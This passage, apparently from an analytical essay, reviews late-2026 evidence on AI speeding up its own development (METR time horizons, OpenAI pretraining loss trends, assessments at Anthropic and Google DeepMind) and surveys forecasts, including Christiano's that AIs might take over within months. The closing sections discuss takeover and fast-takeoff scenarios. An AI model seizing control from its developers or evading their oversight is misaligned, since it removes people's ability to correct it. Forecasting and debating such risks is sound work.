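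METR's doubling times are more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's older data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent under every alternative tested, but that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR has also changed its tasks, which makes horizons harder to compare. On the old tasks, the best horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. Although November's 27 hours is close to the forecast, the two aren't directly comparable because Cotra was forecasting results on the old tasks.

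AI is also weaker where a computer can't check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A researcher needs this kind of judgement to decide what to work on next, so a long time horizon doesn't imply that AI can run a research programme.

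OpenAI's evidence concerns an earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on text from the company's own code. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next, so lower is better.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to 13 of these models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. With natural logarithms, this means the typical probability of the correct text rose by about 2 percent a year before the break and 17 percent a year after it.

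AI research by AI isn't the only possible cause of this striking change. gw pointed out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the fast pace came from OpenAI clearing a backlog and should end once that is done.

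Kaplan noted that log-perplexity also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise solving problems and writing code. Two broader indices of AI capability showed no matching break in early 2026. METR's researchers suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models might differ in how well they use extra written output, as Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

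The most direct evidence about AI speeding up its own development comes from inside Anthropic. METR's researchers estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), they thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. They also saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's explanation for the acceleration.

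A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, offered another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and nobody credited that speedup to AI systems doing research. Anthropic's progress didn't speed up until late 2025, so it might have sped up because Anthropic adopted the same training method a year later. This is a strong objection to attributing the whole change to AI, though it doesn't show that AI contributed nothing.

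Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the assessment as moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed even though its training compute had not started growing faster. This counts against the view that extra research labour barely helps without more chips, but a chip shortage could still cap progress at several times today's pace. Davidson concluded that the feedback "could still go either way".

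Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind, in an interview published on 29 November, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements may be compatible, because if research is getting harder, AI could be doing a lot of useful work while the overall pace stays the same.

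### What people expected in late 2026

Forecasts in late 2026 ranged from months to decades, partly because people were forecasting different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguished three events: the arrival of AI that can take over AI research, the point when people can no longer change the outcome, and a visible takeover. It also reported new forecasts by Christiano and Patel.

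Patel had earlier expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he said AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. Two weeks later he hosted a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which the researcher Ege Erdil defended much longer timelines. Lambert published an AI-written summary of several other forecasts from an interview with three AI researchers.

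| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Christiano | AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months |
| Mowshowitz | Somewhat under a 50 percent chance that AI can take over AI research in 2027 |
| Patel | AI matches the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| John Schulman | AI surpasses top experts at all computer-based work in 3 to 4 years |
| Beren Millidge | The same in about 5 years, in the areas that AI companies focus on |
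| Charlie O'Neill | The same in 5 to 10 years |
| Ngo | No superintelligence within 8 years |
| Erdil | A 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029; full automation most likely around 2040 |

A forecaster can expect full automation to come late without being confident that takeoff will be slow. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, yet he gave a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion within a little over two years.

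Others doubted the strength of the feedback more than the predicted date. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculated that AI's self-improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expected that just maintaining the current pace would require better AI, because each advance takes more resources than the last. He saw no sign of acceleration when he wrote in September. The November measurements weaken that part of his case, but progress can speed up for a while even if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself.

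Lambert expected "lossy self-improvement", in which AI would help with research, but the parts it could automate were too narrow, extra AI agents would add less and less, and companies would still run short of resources. He thought AI might soon make designing and running experiments ten times faster, but he didn't expect the same for forming hypotheses or building intuition, since people would still have to understand the results. His forecast therefore depends partly on people remaining necessary to the research, which someone expecting an intelligence explosion would dispute. He said fundamental breakthroughs, rather than more agents, would change his mind.

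Christiano's forecast is the most surprising, given his earlier views. If AIs took over within a year, there would be no time for world output to double over four years beforehand. By his own test, that would be a fast takeoff, which he gave a probability of about 30 percent in 2021.

The takeoff in Christiano's forecast would still look very different from the one Yudkowsky described in 2001. Yudkowsky worried that a small project's self-altering program might take off before it had general intelligence, perhaps while its programmers were asleep. In Christiano's forecast, the takeoff would involve AIs that millions of people already use, made by companies with enormous computing power and revenue, and would follow months in which outsiders could watch progress accelerate. He has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better, whereas in the 2001 scenario nobody would have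 known when to call for one.
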